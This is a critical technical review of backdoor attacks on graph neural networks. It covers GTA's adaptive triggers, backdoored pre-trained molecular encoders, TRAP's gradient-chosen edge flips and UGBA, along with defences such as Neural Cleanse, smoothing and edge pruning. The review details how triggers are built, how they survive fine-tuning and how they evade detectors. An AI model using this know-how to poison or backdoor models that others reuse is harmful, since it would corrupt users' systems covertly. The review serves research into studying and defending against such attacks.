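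Dong and colleagues also tested a version of GTA that optimises only the trigger's edges. Its success rate was between 48% and 62% on AIDS and between 77% and 84% on the other datasets. They conclude that structure alone makes an inadequate trigger, but the fixed subgraph, which they describe as also ignoring node features, succeeded at least 94% of the time. A well-trained generator could have produced that subgraph for every input, so the poor result probably reflects a training problem. If they used the released GTA code, the cause could be the fault that stops its edge network from learning.

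Khan and colleagues also found that fixed triggers worked well in graph classification. But neither 2025 comparison includes an optimised shared trigger, so neither replaces the 2021 experiment.

### Why adaptation might help

An invented example shows how a node's surroundings can affect which trigger works on it. Suppose every node has a single feature with the value 0.2. The model averages a node's value with those of its neighbours and assigns the target class if the average is at least 0.35. The attacker connects one trigger node with the value 1.0 to a victim node.

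If the victim has two ordinary neighbours, the average is $(3 \times 0.2 + 1.0)/4 = 0.4$ and the attack succeeds. If it has ten, the average is $(11 \times 0.2 + 1.0)/12 \approx 0.27$ and the attack fails, because the extra neighbours dilute the trigger. For a victim with $d$ neighbours, the trigger value $x$ must satisfy

$$\frac{0.2\,(d+1) + x}{d+2} \ge 0.35, \quad\text{so}\quad x \ge 0.15\,d + 0.5$$

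The required value is 0.8 for two neighbours and 2.0 for ten. A generator that reads the neighbourhood can learn this rule.

Yet a shared trigger with the value 2.0 also works on both nodes. In this simple case, adaptation only lets the attacker avoid using a larger value than necessary, which is useful if large values look suspicious. Adaptation becomes essential if the target class also has an upper limit. Suppose the model assigns the target class only to averages between 0.35 and 0.5. The two-neighbour node now needs a trigger value between 0.8 and 1.4, and the ten-neighbour node needs one between 2.0 and 3.8, so no single value works for both.

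The example keeps the model fixed. In a real backdoor attack, the model also learns to respond to the trigger, which can make a shared trigger work where simple averaging would dilute it.

One of Xi and colleagues' explanations for GTA's advantage is that adaptation creates a larger search space. The generator can produce a shared trigger as a special case, so its best possible result on the training graphs is at least as good as that of any shared trigger. Adaptation should therefore not hurt if training goes well, but the size of any benefit on new graphs doesn't follow from this. The extra space is also mostly in the features, because a three-node trigger has only three possible edges and so only eight possible edge patterns.

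Another explanation is fit to local structure, which Xi and colleagues use to account for GTA's larger lead in node classification, where the graphs are bigger and more complicated. The lead over BL-I is indeed larger there, at 37.6 points on Bitcoin and 26.5 on Facebook, compared with at most 19.6 in the graph-classification tasks in the table. But much of this lead comes from optimisation. GTA's lead over BL-II on Facebook was 9.5 points, less than in either Toxicant task. Graph size doesn't predict the gain within graph classification either, since adaptation helped more on Toxicant's small molecules than on WinMal's large call graphs.

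Facebook may be a special case because all its node features are either 0 or 1, which Xi and colleagues note may weaken feature changes. A more direct test of the explanation, which they do not report, would be to give each graph a trigger generated for a different graph. If the success rate hardly fell, the fit between trigger and graph could not be the reason for it.

The evidence on trigger size is more direct. When Xi and colleagues enlarged the triggers from two nodes to six in graph classification, all three attacks became more successful, but the shared triggers improved most. GTA already worked well with small triggers. The invented example is similar if feature values cannot exceed 1.0. One or two trigger nodes are then too weak for the victim with ten neighbours, but three raise the average to 0.37, and the same three also work on the victim with two neighbours. Enlarging a shared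 trigger can thus partly substitute for adapting it to each input. The learned shared triggers in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* reached their full effect at five nodes.

In node classification, the success rate of all three attacks rose and then fell slightly as Xi and colleagues increased the trigger size from 3 to 15 nodes. They suggest that it fell because a larger trigger touches many more surrounding nodes, all of which the attacker has to push into the target class. Success also depended on the trigger's features. On Bitcoin, GTA's success rate rose by about 15 points when the attacker could change 50% of the trigger nodes' features instead of 1%.

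### How much the generated triggers differ

All these explanations depend on the generator producing different triggers for different inputs. Liu and colleagues checked this for node classification, using the trigger nodes directly connected to each victim. They calculated the average cosine similarity between each trigger node's features and those of the other trigger nodes. On Cora, almost all of GTA's triggers shared a single feature pattern. In each of the three citation networks they examined, the connected trigger nodes also all had the same number of edges.

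GTA still succeeded on every triggered node in Cora, 48 points ahead of SBA. If its triggers were practically identical, adapting them to each node can explain little of that lead. The generator seems to have served mainly as an elaborate way to optimise a shared trigger.

However, cosine similarity compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length. The triggers 0.8 and 2.0 in the invented example would therefore count as identical, even though the adaptation consists entirely of the difference between them. The finding also comes from triggers attached to individual nodes, and the generator may behave differently in graph classification, where Xi and colleagues measured a clear gain.

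Liu and colleagues then tried to make the triggers more varied by penalising similarity in the attack loss. On Cora, the heaviest penalty cut the success rate to 59%, against more than 98% with lighter ones. On Pubmed the success rate stayed at 99.7%, but their detector, SimGuard, which looks for unusually similar nodes, still found 99.9% of the triggers. With one setting on Cora, the attack still had a success rate of 82% after SimGuard had removed the triggers it found. Varied triggers are therefore possible to some extent, but training a generator only for attack success does not particularly encourage them.

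### Neural Cleanse and the missing shortcut

Neural Cleanse is a method for finding backdoors in image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that moves inputs from all the other classes into that class. A fixed trigger creates a shortcut to the target class, so the change required for that class should be unusually small.

Xi and colleagues adapted this search to graphs. They measured how much replacing a subgraph changed it by adding up the absolute changes in its nodes' features, including features that describe the connections. They then looked for the replacement with the smallest total change that would make the model assign graphs to a chosen class. They tested this with the ChEMBL encoder on Toxicant, using 100 graphs from each of its two classes.

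They compared the costs for the two classes with a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The null hypothesis was that the minimum perturbation cost of the target class is significantly lower than that of the other class. This reverses the usual reading of the result, because a small p-value rejects that hypothesis and so means that detection failed when the model has a backdoor.

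| What the search may vary between graphs | Clean model | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Features only | $5.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Edges and features | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Both shared triggers left a visible difference between the classes, and the test did not reject the hypothesis that inputs need less change to reach the target class than to reach the others. The model with GTA's backdoor looked much like the clean one. Xi and colleagues explain that GTA can create a different shortcut for each graph, so a search for one change that works on the whole class finds nothing unusual. Such a search would also fail in the invented example with an upper limit, because no single trigger value works on both nodes.

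That explanation is incomplete. In the bottom row of the table, the search could use different edges and features for every graph, which should have allowed it to find shortcuts specific to each graph, but it still missed GTA. Another possible reason is that GTA's shortcuts require large feature changes. The generator's loss rewards success and does not penalise such changes, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for small ones.

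The test is also weaker than the p-values suggest. A large p-value means only that the test failed to rule out a target class that is easy to reach, and 0.084 is not far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Xi and colleagues also knew which class was the target. The very small p-values for the clean model imply that its other class was easier to reach over at least part of the range, so a defender who didn't know which class to suspect might well have raised a false alarm about a clean model.

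Dong and colleagues later applied Neural Cleanse with a simpler search, which adds one perturbation to the features of every node. In graph classification, the fixed subgraph again produced a clear difference between classes. In node classification, the method detected none of the attacks, including one with a fixed feature pattern, so failure to detect a backdoor is not evidence that its trigger is adaptive.

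### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, like the subsampling defence of Zhang and colleagues, takes a majority vote over damaged copies of the input graph. In the version Xi and colleagues used, a typical setting deletes 20% of the nodes and sets 20% of the remaining nodes' features to zero. The damage is meant to break the trigger in most copies but leave enough of the graph to classify.

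Xi and colleagues found that heavier smoothing lowered GTA's success rate but also reduced accuracy on clean graphs. They concluded that smoothing may not be a viable defence.

Dong and colleagues' results show the size of this trade-off. They deleted 40% of the nodes and set 40% of the remaining features to zero. Averaged over the same nine combinations of dataset and architecture, GTA's success rate fell from 98.9% to 83.2%, and the fixed subgraph's fell from 97.6% to 71.6%. The defence lowered a clean model's accuracy by 0.8 to 7.3 points, with an average of 3.8.

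If each node has a 40% chance of deletion, all three nodes of a small trigger survive in only 22% of the copies, so the majority vote will keep returning the target class only if damaged triggers often still work. GTA's triggers seem to tolerate this damage better, since their lead over the fixed subgraph grew from about 1 point to nearly 12. This may be because they adapt to each input, or because their optimised features remain effective when part of the trigger is missing. Distinguishing the two explanations would require running the same test on an optimised shared trigger. The advantage also depends on the defence. When Liu and colleagues pruned edges between dissimilar nodes on Cora, GTA's success rate fell to 5%, below the random trigger's 19%.

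## Backdoored pre-trained models reused for new tasks

Xi and colleagues trained the encoder themselves in most of their experiments, but in the most realistic one they used an encoder that other researchers had published. This five-layer graph convolutional network had been pre-trained on 456,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their biological effects, to predict the results of 1,310 kinds of biochemical assay (laboratory test). *Pre-training with Graph Transformers* (2026) describes training on such assays as the most common set-up in earlier studies, so many users could plausibly start from an encoder of this type. Xi's team backdoored the encoder and transferred it to the AIDS and Toxicant tasks, which both involve separating active from inactive compounds.

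### From the released encoder to the user's classifier

The attacker has full control at the start of the chain, none in the middle and some at the end.

1. **Altering the encoder.** The attacker downloads the clean encoder, trains the trigger generator and changes the encoder's weights. The attacker also decides how many training steps to spend on preserving clean behaviour for each step spent on the attack. More of them reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but also the success rate.
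2. **Publishing it.** The altered encoder may no longer work well with the classifier for the original assays. The attacker can retrain that classifier on the pre-training data, so that the published model reaches its advertised accuracy and passes an ordinary check.
3. **Adding a classifier.** The user discards the old classifier and attaches a new one. By default this is a single fully connected layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The attacker has no say in this choice.
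4. **Fine-tuning.** The user trains the system on 40% of the downstream dataset, which is 800 molecules for AIDS and about 4,100 for Toxicant. The attacker controls neither these data nor the training method.
5. **Using the model.** The attacker runs the generator on a new graph and inserts the resulting trigger. In the experiments, a quarter of the remaining graphs received triggers.

Xi and colleagues say that the attack needs no knowledge of downstream models or fine-tuning strategies. However, it still uses the encoder's weights, a labelled sample of downstream data and a target class chosen from that task's labels. The attack therefore depends on the user's task, and an attacker who prepares a backdoor for toxicity prediction has no reason to expect it to work for someone who uses the same encoder to predict solubility.

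The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* makes the same point about attacks on pre-trained models in general. It adds that the attacker may be able to guess the task and collect the data from public sources. This is easy for a public benchmark such as Toxicant, but much harder if a drug company fine-tunes the encoder on its own unpublished assays.

### How much downstream data the attacker needs

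The percentages in the table are shares of the whole downstream dataset. BL-I and BL-II are the two optimised shared triggers from the previous section.

| Task | Attacker's share of the data | Approximate number of graphs | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL to AIDS | 0.2% | 4 | 68.2% | 77.3% | 94.4% |
| ChEMBL to AIDS | 1% | 20 | 92.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| ChEMBL to AIDS | 5% | 100 | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
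| ChEMBL to Toxicant | 0.2% | 21 | 78.0% | 78.8% | 92.5% |
| ChEMBL to Toxicant | 1% | 103 | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| ChEMBL to Toxicant | 5% | 516 | 92.7% | 94.1% | 99.2% |

GTA's success rate depends least on the amount of data. On Toxicant, increasing the data from 21 graphs to 516 raises it by 6.7 points, compared with 15.3 for BL-II. The loss of clean accuracy also shrinks with more data. For GTA, this loss falls from 1.5 points to 0.3 on AIDS and never exceeds 0.4 on Toxicant.

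The definition of the success rate does not specify whether the triggered graphs included some that already belonged to the target class. About 13% of Toxicant molecules are in that class. If the triggered graphs included the same share, all classified correctly, excluding them would lower GTA's success rate only from 92.5% to 91.4%.

The AIDS result with four graphs is the most surprising in the table. The attack loss requires at least one graph from the target class, which makes up a fifth of the dataset. Four graphs drawn at random would include none from that class about 41% of the time, so the sample either included one by chance or was chosen to cover both classes. That leaves at most three graphs from which the generator can learn to vary its triggers, yet GTA succeeds on 94.4% of the triggered test graphs and beats BL-II by 17 points.

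Three examples seem too few for a network to learn to fit triggers to individual molecules. The generator may instead have found a single trigger that works on nearly all of them, as it seems to have done in the node-classification tests of Liu and colleagues. Because the sample is so small, the result could also depend heavily on which four graphs the attacker had, and the table gives only one figure for each setting.

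### Whether a published encoder is easier to attack

Xi and colleagues write that GTA appears slightly more effective on the published encoder than on the encoders they trained. They suggest that multi-task pre-training produces embeddings that transfer better to new tasks, and that the backdoor transfers better with them. Their tables only partly support this.

| Downstream task and encoder | GTA at 0.2% | GTA at 1% | GTA at 5% | Clean accuracy |
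|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, encoder trained on Toxicant | 91.4% | 98.0% | 100% | 93.9% |
| AIDS, ChEMBL encoder | 94.4% | 99.0% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Toxicant, encoder trained on AIDS | 94.3% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.4% |
| Toxicant, ChEMBL encoder | 92.5% | 96.4% | 99.2% | 94.1% |

On Toxicant, GTA did worse on the ChEMBL encoder than on the self-trained one with every amount of data. The two shared triggers did better on the ChEMBL encoder in all the comparisons. As an example, the paper's text gives BL-II's success rate on AIDS as 86.1% with the self-trained encoder and 94.1% with the ChEMBL encoder, but the tables show that these are the Toxicant figures. On AIDS, the rate rose from 97.2% to 100%.

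The explanation is also doubtful because the ChEMBL encoder gave lower clean accuracy on both tasks, and better transfer should not reduce accuracy. *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks* (2019), which Xi and colleagues cite for the benefits of this training, warns that multi-task training on whole graphs can fail to give transferable embeddings when used alone. It recommends training the encoder on individual nodes first.

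The ChEMBL encoder is also deeper, with five layers where the self-trained ones have two. In a separate test on AIDS, with encoders trained on Toxicant, GTA's success rate was 95.4% with one layer, 98.0% with two and 99.1% with three. Greater depth alone could therefore explain the small gain on AIDS, even if the embeddings transfer equally well.

### Changing the downstream classifier

Xi and colleagues tested whether the backdoor depends on the user's classifier by replacing the neural classifier with three others, using the ChEMBL encoder on Toxicant. Naive Bayes estimates how each feature is distributed within each class and picks the most probable class. A random forest takes a vote over many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

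| Classifier | Clean accuracy | BL-II | GTA | Accuracy lost with GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural (default) | 94.1% | 86.0% | 96.4% | 0.1 points |
| Naive Bayes | 95.4% | 92.4% | 99.5% | 0.7 points |
| Random forest | 97.4% | 88.0% | 90.1% | 0.6 points |
| Gradient boosting | 97.4% | 89.3% | 94.0% | 0.6 points |

The backdoor works with all four classifiers, which is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know which one the user will pick. A user could switch to the random forest, which resists GTA best and ties for the highest clean accuracy, but nine out of ten attacks would still succeed.

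These tests may also have changed the fine-tuning method. Full tuning updates the encoder using gradients passed back from the classifier, and standard decision trees do not supply gradients. Someone using a random forest must therefore leave the encoder as downloaded or fine-tune it beforehand with another classifier. Xi and colleagues say only that the GNN was "fixed as GCN", which could refer to its weights or just its architecture. If the weights stayed frozen, part of the difference between the neural classifier and the others comes from the tuning, not the classifier.

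### The near-linearity argument

The attacker can only bring the embeddings of triggered graphs close to those of the target class, which doesn't by itself explain why an unknown classifier should output that class. Xi and colleagues take their explanation from an earlier paper by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, which describes an attack on image and speech models. Two of those researchers also worked on GTA.

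Let $\tilde G$ be a triggered graph, $f_\theta$ the backdoored encoder and $h$ the user's classifier. The argument compares two distances, with both averages taken over graphs $G$ of the target class:

$$\Delta_f = \big\lVert f_\theta(\tilde G) - \mathbb{E}_G[f_\theta(G)] \big\rVert, \qquad \Delta_{h\circ f} = \big\lVert h(f_\theta(\tilde G)) - \mathbb{E}_G[h(f_\theta(G))] \big\rVert$$

$\Delta_f$ is the distance between the triggered graph's embedding and the average embedding of the target class, which the attacker can reduce during training. $\Delta_{h\circ f}$ is the corresponding distance between the classifier's outputs, which the attacker cannot see. If the two distances are proportional, reducing $\Delta_f$ also reduces $\Delta_{h\circ f}$, and the classifier will probably assign the target class. Xi and colleagues call a classifier with this property pseudo-linear and argue that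 most downstream classifiers are simple enough to be approximately pseudo-linear.

For an exactly linear classifier, a short calculation shows why this works. The default classifier computes its class scores as $h(z) = Wz + b$, and the softmax that follows does not change which score is highest. For a linear function, the average of the outputs is the output for the average embedding, so

$$h(f_\theta(\tilde G)) - \mathbb{E}_G[h(f_\theta(G))] = W\big(f_\theta(\tilde G) - \mathbb{E}_G[f_\theta(G)]\big)$$

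and therefore $\Delta_{h\circ f} \le \lVert W \rVert\, \Delta_f$, where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. As the embedding approaches the class average, the scores have to approach the average scores of the class. This holds for every $W$, so the attacker does not need to know it.

### Where the argument can fail

Under the bound, the scores will be close if the embedding is close enough, but how close it has to be depends on the classifier. Suppose the target class has two graphs, with embeddings (4, 0) and (6, 0), and a triggered graph has the embedding (5, 1). All three embeddings are at distance 1 from the class average. One user's linear classifier computes the score $z_1 - 3$ from an embedding $(z_1, z_2)$ and assigns the target class when the score is positive. The real graphs score 1 and 3, the triggered graph scores 2, and the attack succeeds.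 Another user's classifier, also linear, computes $z_1 - 3z_2 - 3$. The real graphs still score 1 and 3, but the triggered graph scores −1 and the attack fails. This can happen because the attack loss treats all directions in the embedding space alike, while a classifier may be far more sensitive to some of them.

A non-linear classifier may not assign an embedding to a class even if the embedding's distance from the class average is zero. Molecules can be toxic for different reasons, so the toxic class might form two clusters, for instance around (0, 0) and (10, 0), with harmless molecules around (5, 0). The average of the toxic class is (5, 0), in the middle of the harmless molecules. A random forest can learn both clusters and will correctly label that point harmless. No linear classifier could separate these classes, so a user would have to choose a more flexible classifier or fine-tune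 the encoder.

The attacker also has to estimate the class average from a sample. With 0.2% of Toxicant, that sample would contain about three toxic molecules, and an embedding close to their average may not be close to the average of all 1,333. This probably explains part of the gain from additional data.

The classifier results loosely fit the argument. Both tree-based classifiers, which divide the embedding space into boxes, resisted GTA better than the linear layer did. But naive Bayes, which is not generally linear, was the easiest to attack. Its common Gaussian version models each class as a distribution centred on the class average, so an embedding near that average looks typical of the class. Closeness to the average may matter more than linearity. Measuring how closely the two distances are related would test the argument directly, but neither paper reports doing so.

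A user can weaken such an attack by choosing a more complicated classifier, but none of those tested came close to stopping it. When Ji and colleagues tested three on skin-cancer images, adding a fully connected layer left the attack's success rate at 99%, a residual block gave 94% and a convolutional layer 80%. Xi and colleagues argue that more complicated classifiers are hard to train when data are scarce, but their own results weaken this objection, because the tree-based classifiers were the most accurate of the four. Ji and colleagues suggest, more convincingly, that the true relation between embeddings and classes may itself be nearly linear, in which case any well-trained classifier will learn something close to it.

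### Fine-tuning and the earlier attacks on image models

The near-linearity argument depends on the encoder staying the same, but full tuning changes it. Xi and colleagues used full tuning by default and report no separate result for partial tuning. They also do not show how the success rate changes with longer fine-tuning.

Two attacks on image models had already addressed this problem. Ji and colleagues altered a small share of an encoder's weights so that one chosen input, such as a particular patient's skin image, would receive the wrong label. Their attacker needs only one reference input from the target class, while GTA requires a labelled sample. But the backdoor works only for the chosen inputs and slightly altered versions of them, whereas GTA's generator can attack any graph. Full tuning did not remove Ji and colleagues' backdoor, and its success rate on skin images levelled off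 at about 96% after 400 passes over the data.

In Ji and colleagues' speech-recognition tests, the attack worked best when it altered the encoder's middle layers. Fine-tuning easily erased changes near the output, while changes near the input had to be large and damaged accuracy. Partial tuning left the attack with a 100% success rate, but it lowered accuracy by about 12 points, so Ji and colleagues thought users were unlikely to choose it.

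Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, proposed the latent backdoor, which is closer to GTA. The attacker optimises a small square pattern so that any image containing it produces internal features like those of a target class, then adjusts the model's weights to bring the features closer. The published model does not have the target class among its outputs, so the backdoor becomes active only when a user adds that class and trains the model to recognise it. With 3 to 50 images of the target class, the attack succeeded at least 96.6% of the time on four tasks. With a single image, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% on handwritten digits to 92.4% on faces.

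Yao and colleagues alter the weights using a loss that combines the ordinary classification loss with the distance between triggered and target-class features. The distance term creates the backdoor, and GTA's retention loss, as printed, lacks it. The main difference between the methods is that GTA computes a new trigger for each input, while the latent backdoor uses one optimised pattern for all inputs.

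Yao and colleagues keep fine-tuning from erasing the backdoor by placing it in layers that the user is expected to freeze. The attacker can recommend freezing those layers, since publishers of pre-trained models often give such advice. If the user follows it, triggered images and real images of the target class still produce similar features after training. Of the four defences they tested, only fine-tuning more of the layers disrupted the attack, and this may reduce accuracy.

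GTA has no such advantage under full tuning, since the user retrains every layer, yet it still succeeded on 96.4% of Toxicant graphs and 99.0% of AIDS graphs. Perhaps fine-tuning on clean graphs barely changes the model's response to triggers because the data contains no triggered graphs. But the triggers may also work as evasion attacks, which don't need a backdoor. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, from 2025, treats survival under fine-tuning as a separate goal.

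## Poisoning training data through a surrogate model: TRAP and UGBA

An attacker who can alter only the training data cannot optimise a trigger against the victim's model, because the victim trains it later and in private, perhaps with an architecture the attacker does not expect. The attacker instead trains a surrogate model, designs triggers that work on it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack made for one model to work on another.

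TRAP (2022) targets graph classification, and UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack, 2023) targets node classification. Both use a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) as the surrogate. Each layer takes a weighted average of a node's vector and its neighbours' vectors. TRAP trains its surrogate once, on clean data, while UGBA keeps training its surrogate on the poisoned data as the triggers improve.

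### TRAP: edge changes chosen by gradient

*Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* introduced TRAP, which uses no trigger generator. Its trigger is a set of edges that the attacker adds to or deletes from the graph, five by default. The attacker adds no nodes and does not change the features.

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graphs.
2. Take a graph from outside the target class, give it the target label, and compute the surrogate's loss for that label.
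3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix, the table that has a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Score each pair, and flip the five pairs with the highest scores.
5. Put the altered graphs into the training set with the target label. They make up about 5% of it.

To attack a new graph later, the attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 on it. For nodes $u$ and $v$ with entry $a_{uv}$, the score is

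$$S(u,v) = \frac{\partial L_{atk}}{\partial a_{uv}}\,(2a_{uv} - 1)$$

The factor in brackets is 1 if the edge exists and −1 if it doesn't, so the score approximates how much the loss would fall if the attacker deleted the existing edge or added the missing one. Suppose the edge A–B exists and has a gradient of 0.3. Weakening it lowers the loss, and its score is 0.3. The pair A–C has no edge and a gradient of −0.5, so its score is 0.5. The pair B–D also has no edge, but its gradient is 0.4, so adding the edge would raise the loss and the score is −0.4. An attacker with a budget of two changes adds A–C and deletes A–B.

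The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, while the attacker removes or adds the whole edge. The attacker also chooses all five flips using gradients on the unaltered graph, which ignores any effect of one flip on the next.

Nothing in the procedure makes the triggers of two graphs look alike, so the victim has no recurring shape to memorise. The triggers share only an effect, which is to move each graph towards the target class according to the surrogate. The TRAP paper compares the altered graphs to adversarial examples. If a trigger is fully effective, a clean model already assigns the graph to the target class, and training on that graph teaches the victim little. Part of TRAP's success could therefore be evasion, as with GTA, and the paper does not report testing the triggers on a clean victim.

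They did vary the amount of poison, which gives some indication of how much of the success rate comes from the backdoor. On FRANKENSTEIN, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, the success rate against a GCN rose from about 60% when 1% of the training data was poisoned to 96% at 7%, so at least 36 points must come from the poisoning. Against a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them, the rate was already about 95% with 1% of the data (some 30 graphs) poisoned, so much less of it can be traced to the backdoor this way.

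### How well TRAP transfers

The researchers trained four kinds of victim model on the poisoned data: another GCN, a graph attention network (GAT), a GIN and GraphSAGE, which applies separate weights to a node's own vector and the average of its neighbours' vectors. The table's last two columns show averages over the same four victims for GTA, run here as a data-poisoning attack with a GCN surrogate, and for the fixed subgraph of Zhang and colleagues.

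| Dataset | TRAP on GCN | TRAP on GAT | TRAP on GIN | TRAP on GraphSAGE | GTA | Fixed subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | 96.0% | 82.1% | 98.2% | 100% | 87% | 78% |
| Fingerprint | 72.4% | 86.2% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 62% | 37% |
| PROTEINS | 77.8% | 55.6% | 68.9% | 55.6% | 54% | 35% |
| WinMal | 75.9% | 72.2% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 26% | 52% |

TRAP transfers from a GCN to the other architectures, though its success rate drops by an average of 18 points on PROTEINS and 11 on WinMal. It hardly changes on the other two datasets. The WinMal result is the most impressive, because five edges are a tiny fraction of the 1,849 in an average WinMal graph.

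The attack had a 100% success rate against GraphSAGE on FRANKENSTEIN, but the clean model barely worked. It was only 59% accurate, when always guessing the larger class would score 55%. The test sets were also small. The published rates are consistent with about 173 triggered graphs on FRANKENSTEIN and between 45 and 58 on the other datasets, where a single graph changes the success rate by around two percentage points. The paper gives no error bars.

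GTA does far worse here than in Xi and colleagues' own tests, where it succeeded on every WinMal graph. Some of the drop must be because the attacker no longer sets the model's weights. But the paper describes GTA's generator as a three-layer fully connected network, which matches GTA's released code rather than its published method. If the researchers used that code unchanged, GTA's edge network never learned, and the comparison overstates TRAP's advantage.

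A second set of victims had layers twice as wide as the surrogate's. TRAP's average over all 16 combinations of dataset and architecture fell only from 75% to 73%, while GTA's fell from 57% to 45%. The researchers conclude that GTA is sensitive to the victim's structure. But the fixed subgraph's average fell almost as much, from 50% to 40%. It uses no surrogate, so a mismatch between surrogate and victim can't explain its drop. Wider models may be harder to poison with these triggers.

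No independent test of TRAP settles the matter. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) lists results for TRAP, GTA and the fixed subgraph on PROTEINS, but these match the 2022 figures to two decimal places for all three architectures it covers.

The researchers attribute the transfer to message passing, which works similarly in all four architectures. An edge change that distorts one model's averaging should therefore distort another's. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same explanation for a later attack, BA-Logic, which leaves all labels correct and stayed effective as the surrogate and victim each varied over six architectures. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the victim trains on the triggers and can learn to respond to them even if it processes graphs quite differently from the surrogate. For example, the fixed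 subgraph, which uses no surrogate, averaged 78% on FRANKENSTEIN.

### Small changes and the subsampling defence

How noticeable TRAP's changes are depends on the size of the graph, although the paper describes them as small enough to escape notice. Fingerprint graphs have 7.6 edges on average, so five edge flips equal about two-thirds of the edge count. With a single flip, the attack success rate on that dataset was between 25% and 45%, depending on the architecture. Increasing the number of flips from five to seven raised the success rate little on Fingerprint or PROTEINS, though it helped slightly on the much larger WinMal graphs.

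The researchers also tested the randomised subsampling of Zhang and colleagues, again keeping a tenth of each graph.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before and after | TRAP's success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | 67% → 51% | 96% → 28% |
| Fingerprint | 82% → 81% | 72% → 64% |
| PROTEINS | 72% → 41% | 78% → 61% |
| WinMal | 83% → 78% | 76% → 66% |

On FRANKENSTEIN and PROTEINS, the defended model is less accurate than one that always guesses the larger class, so the defence is impractical. On the other two datasets, the loss of accuracy is acceptable and the defence lowers the attack success rate by about ten points. The paper's explanation, that subsampling can't fully destroy such a small change, is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a larger trigger survives subsampling better. In 59% of copies, the random tenth of node pairs contains none of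 the five flipped pairs. If the attack still succeeds, it may be because the defended model assigns many graphs to the target class even without a trigger. A test on untriggered graphs would have shown whether it does.

TRAP's method is infeasible for node classification on a large graph because the gradient has an entry for every pair of nodes. OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, has more than 14 billion pairs. For this reason, and because attackers rarely control existing users, Dai and colleagues attach a few new nodes to each victim node instead.

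### The pruning test and homophily

Before designing UGBA, Dai and colleagues tested the existing attacks on OGB-arxiv with GraphSAGE as the victim and at most three trigger nodes per poisoned node. Two of these attacks, SBA-Samp and SBA-Gen, use fixed triggers. SBA-Samp copies the trigger nodes' features from real nodes, while SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the real features.

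| Poisoned nodes | GTA | SBA-Gen | SBA-Samp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 37.4% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| 240 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 72.4% | 32.1% | 10.8% |
| 800 | 82.7% | 54.3% | 34.5% |
| 2,400 | 94.8% | 85.9% | 75.5% |

GTA is the only attack that works at all with 80 poisoned nodes, but its lead over SBA-Gen shrinks to 9 points with 2,400. This suggests that learned triggers mainly let the attacker poison fewer nodes, which reduces the risk of discovery because any false label could be noticed.

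Dai and colleagues then tried two simple defences on the graph with 2,400 poisoned nodes. Prune deletes the 10% of edges that connect the least similar nodes, measured by the cosine similarity of their features. Prune+LD also discards the labels of the nodes those edges connected.

| Trigger | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 61.0% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| SBA-Gen | 70.8% | 31.2% | 15.3% |
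| GTA | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

The scores without a defence should equal those in the last row of the previous table, since the settings are the same. GTA's scores match, but both fixed triggers score about 15 points lower here. The version that Dai and colleagues published at the 2023 Web Conference has the same unexplained discrepancy. The discrepancy affects how much pruning weakens the fixed triggers, but not which attack survives best.

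The attack that is strongest without a defence is the weakest when a defence is applied, probably because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features. In a citation graph, for example, a paper on graph theory mostly cites papers with a similar vocabulary, so a link between two very different nodes stands out. Suppose a victim node has the features (1, 0) and an ordinary neighbour has (0.96, 0.28), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.96. If the generator produces a trigger node with the features (0.28, 0.96), its similarity to the victim is only 0.28. A defender who cuts every edge with a similarity below 0.8 therefore disconnects the trigger and keeps the neighbour.

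GTA's training favours such features. Message passing averages a node's features with its neighbours', and a new neighbour identical to the victim leaves that average unchanged. A trigger of one or two nodes therefore has to differ from the victim to change its prediction, and GTA's loss does not penalize the difference. SBA-Gen's features have the same average and spread as real ones, so more of its edges look normal. Dai and colleagues plotted edge similarities on OGB-arxiv and found much lower values for GTA's trigger edges than for clean edges.

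An optimised shared trigger would probably fail in the same way, because the problem is optimising only for success, but Dai and colleagues didn't test one. The reversal also appears in only one setting. With 160 poisoned nodes on the same graph, pruning reduced the success of every older attack to almost zero, and on Pubmed, GTA kept slightly more of its success than the fixed triggers did.

Pruning a clean graph lowers accuracy by about three points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but not on Pubmed. A defender might well accept this loss to stop GTA.

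### UGBA: which nodes to poison

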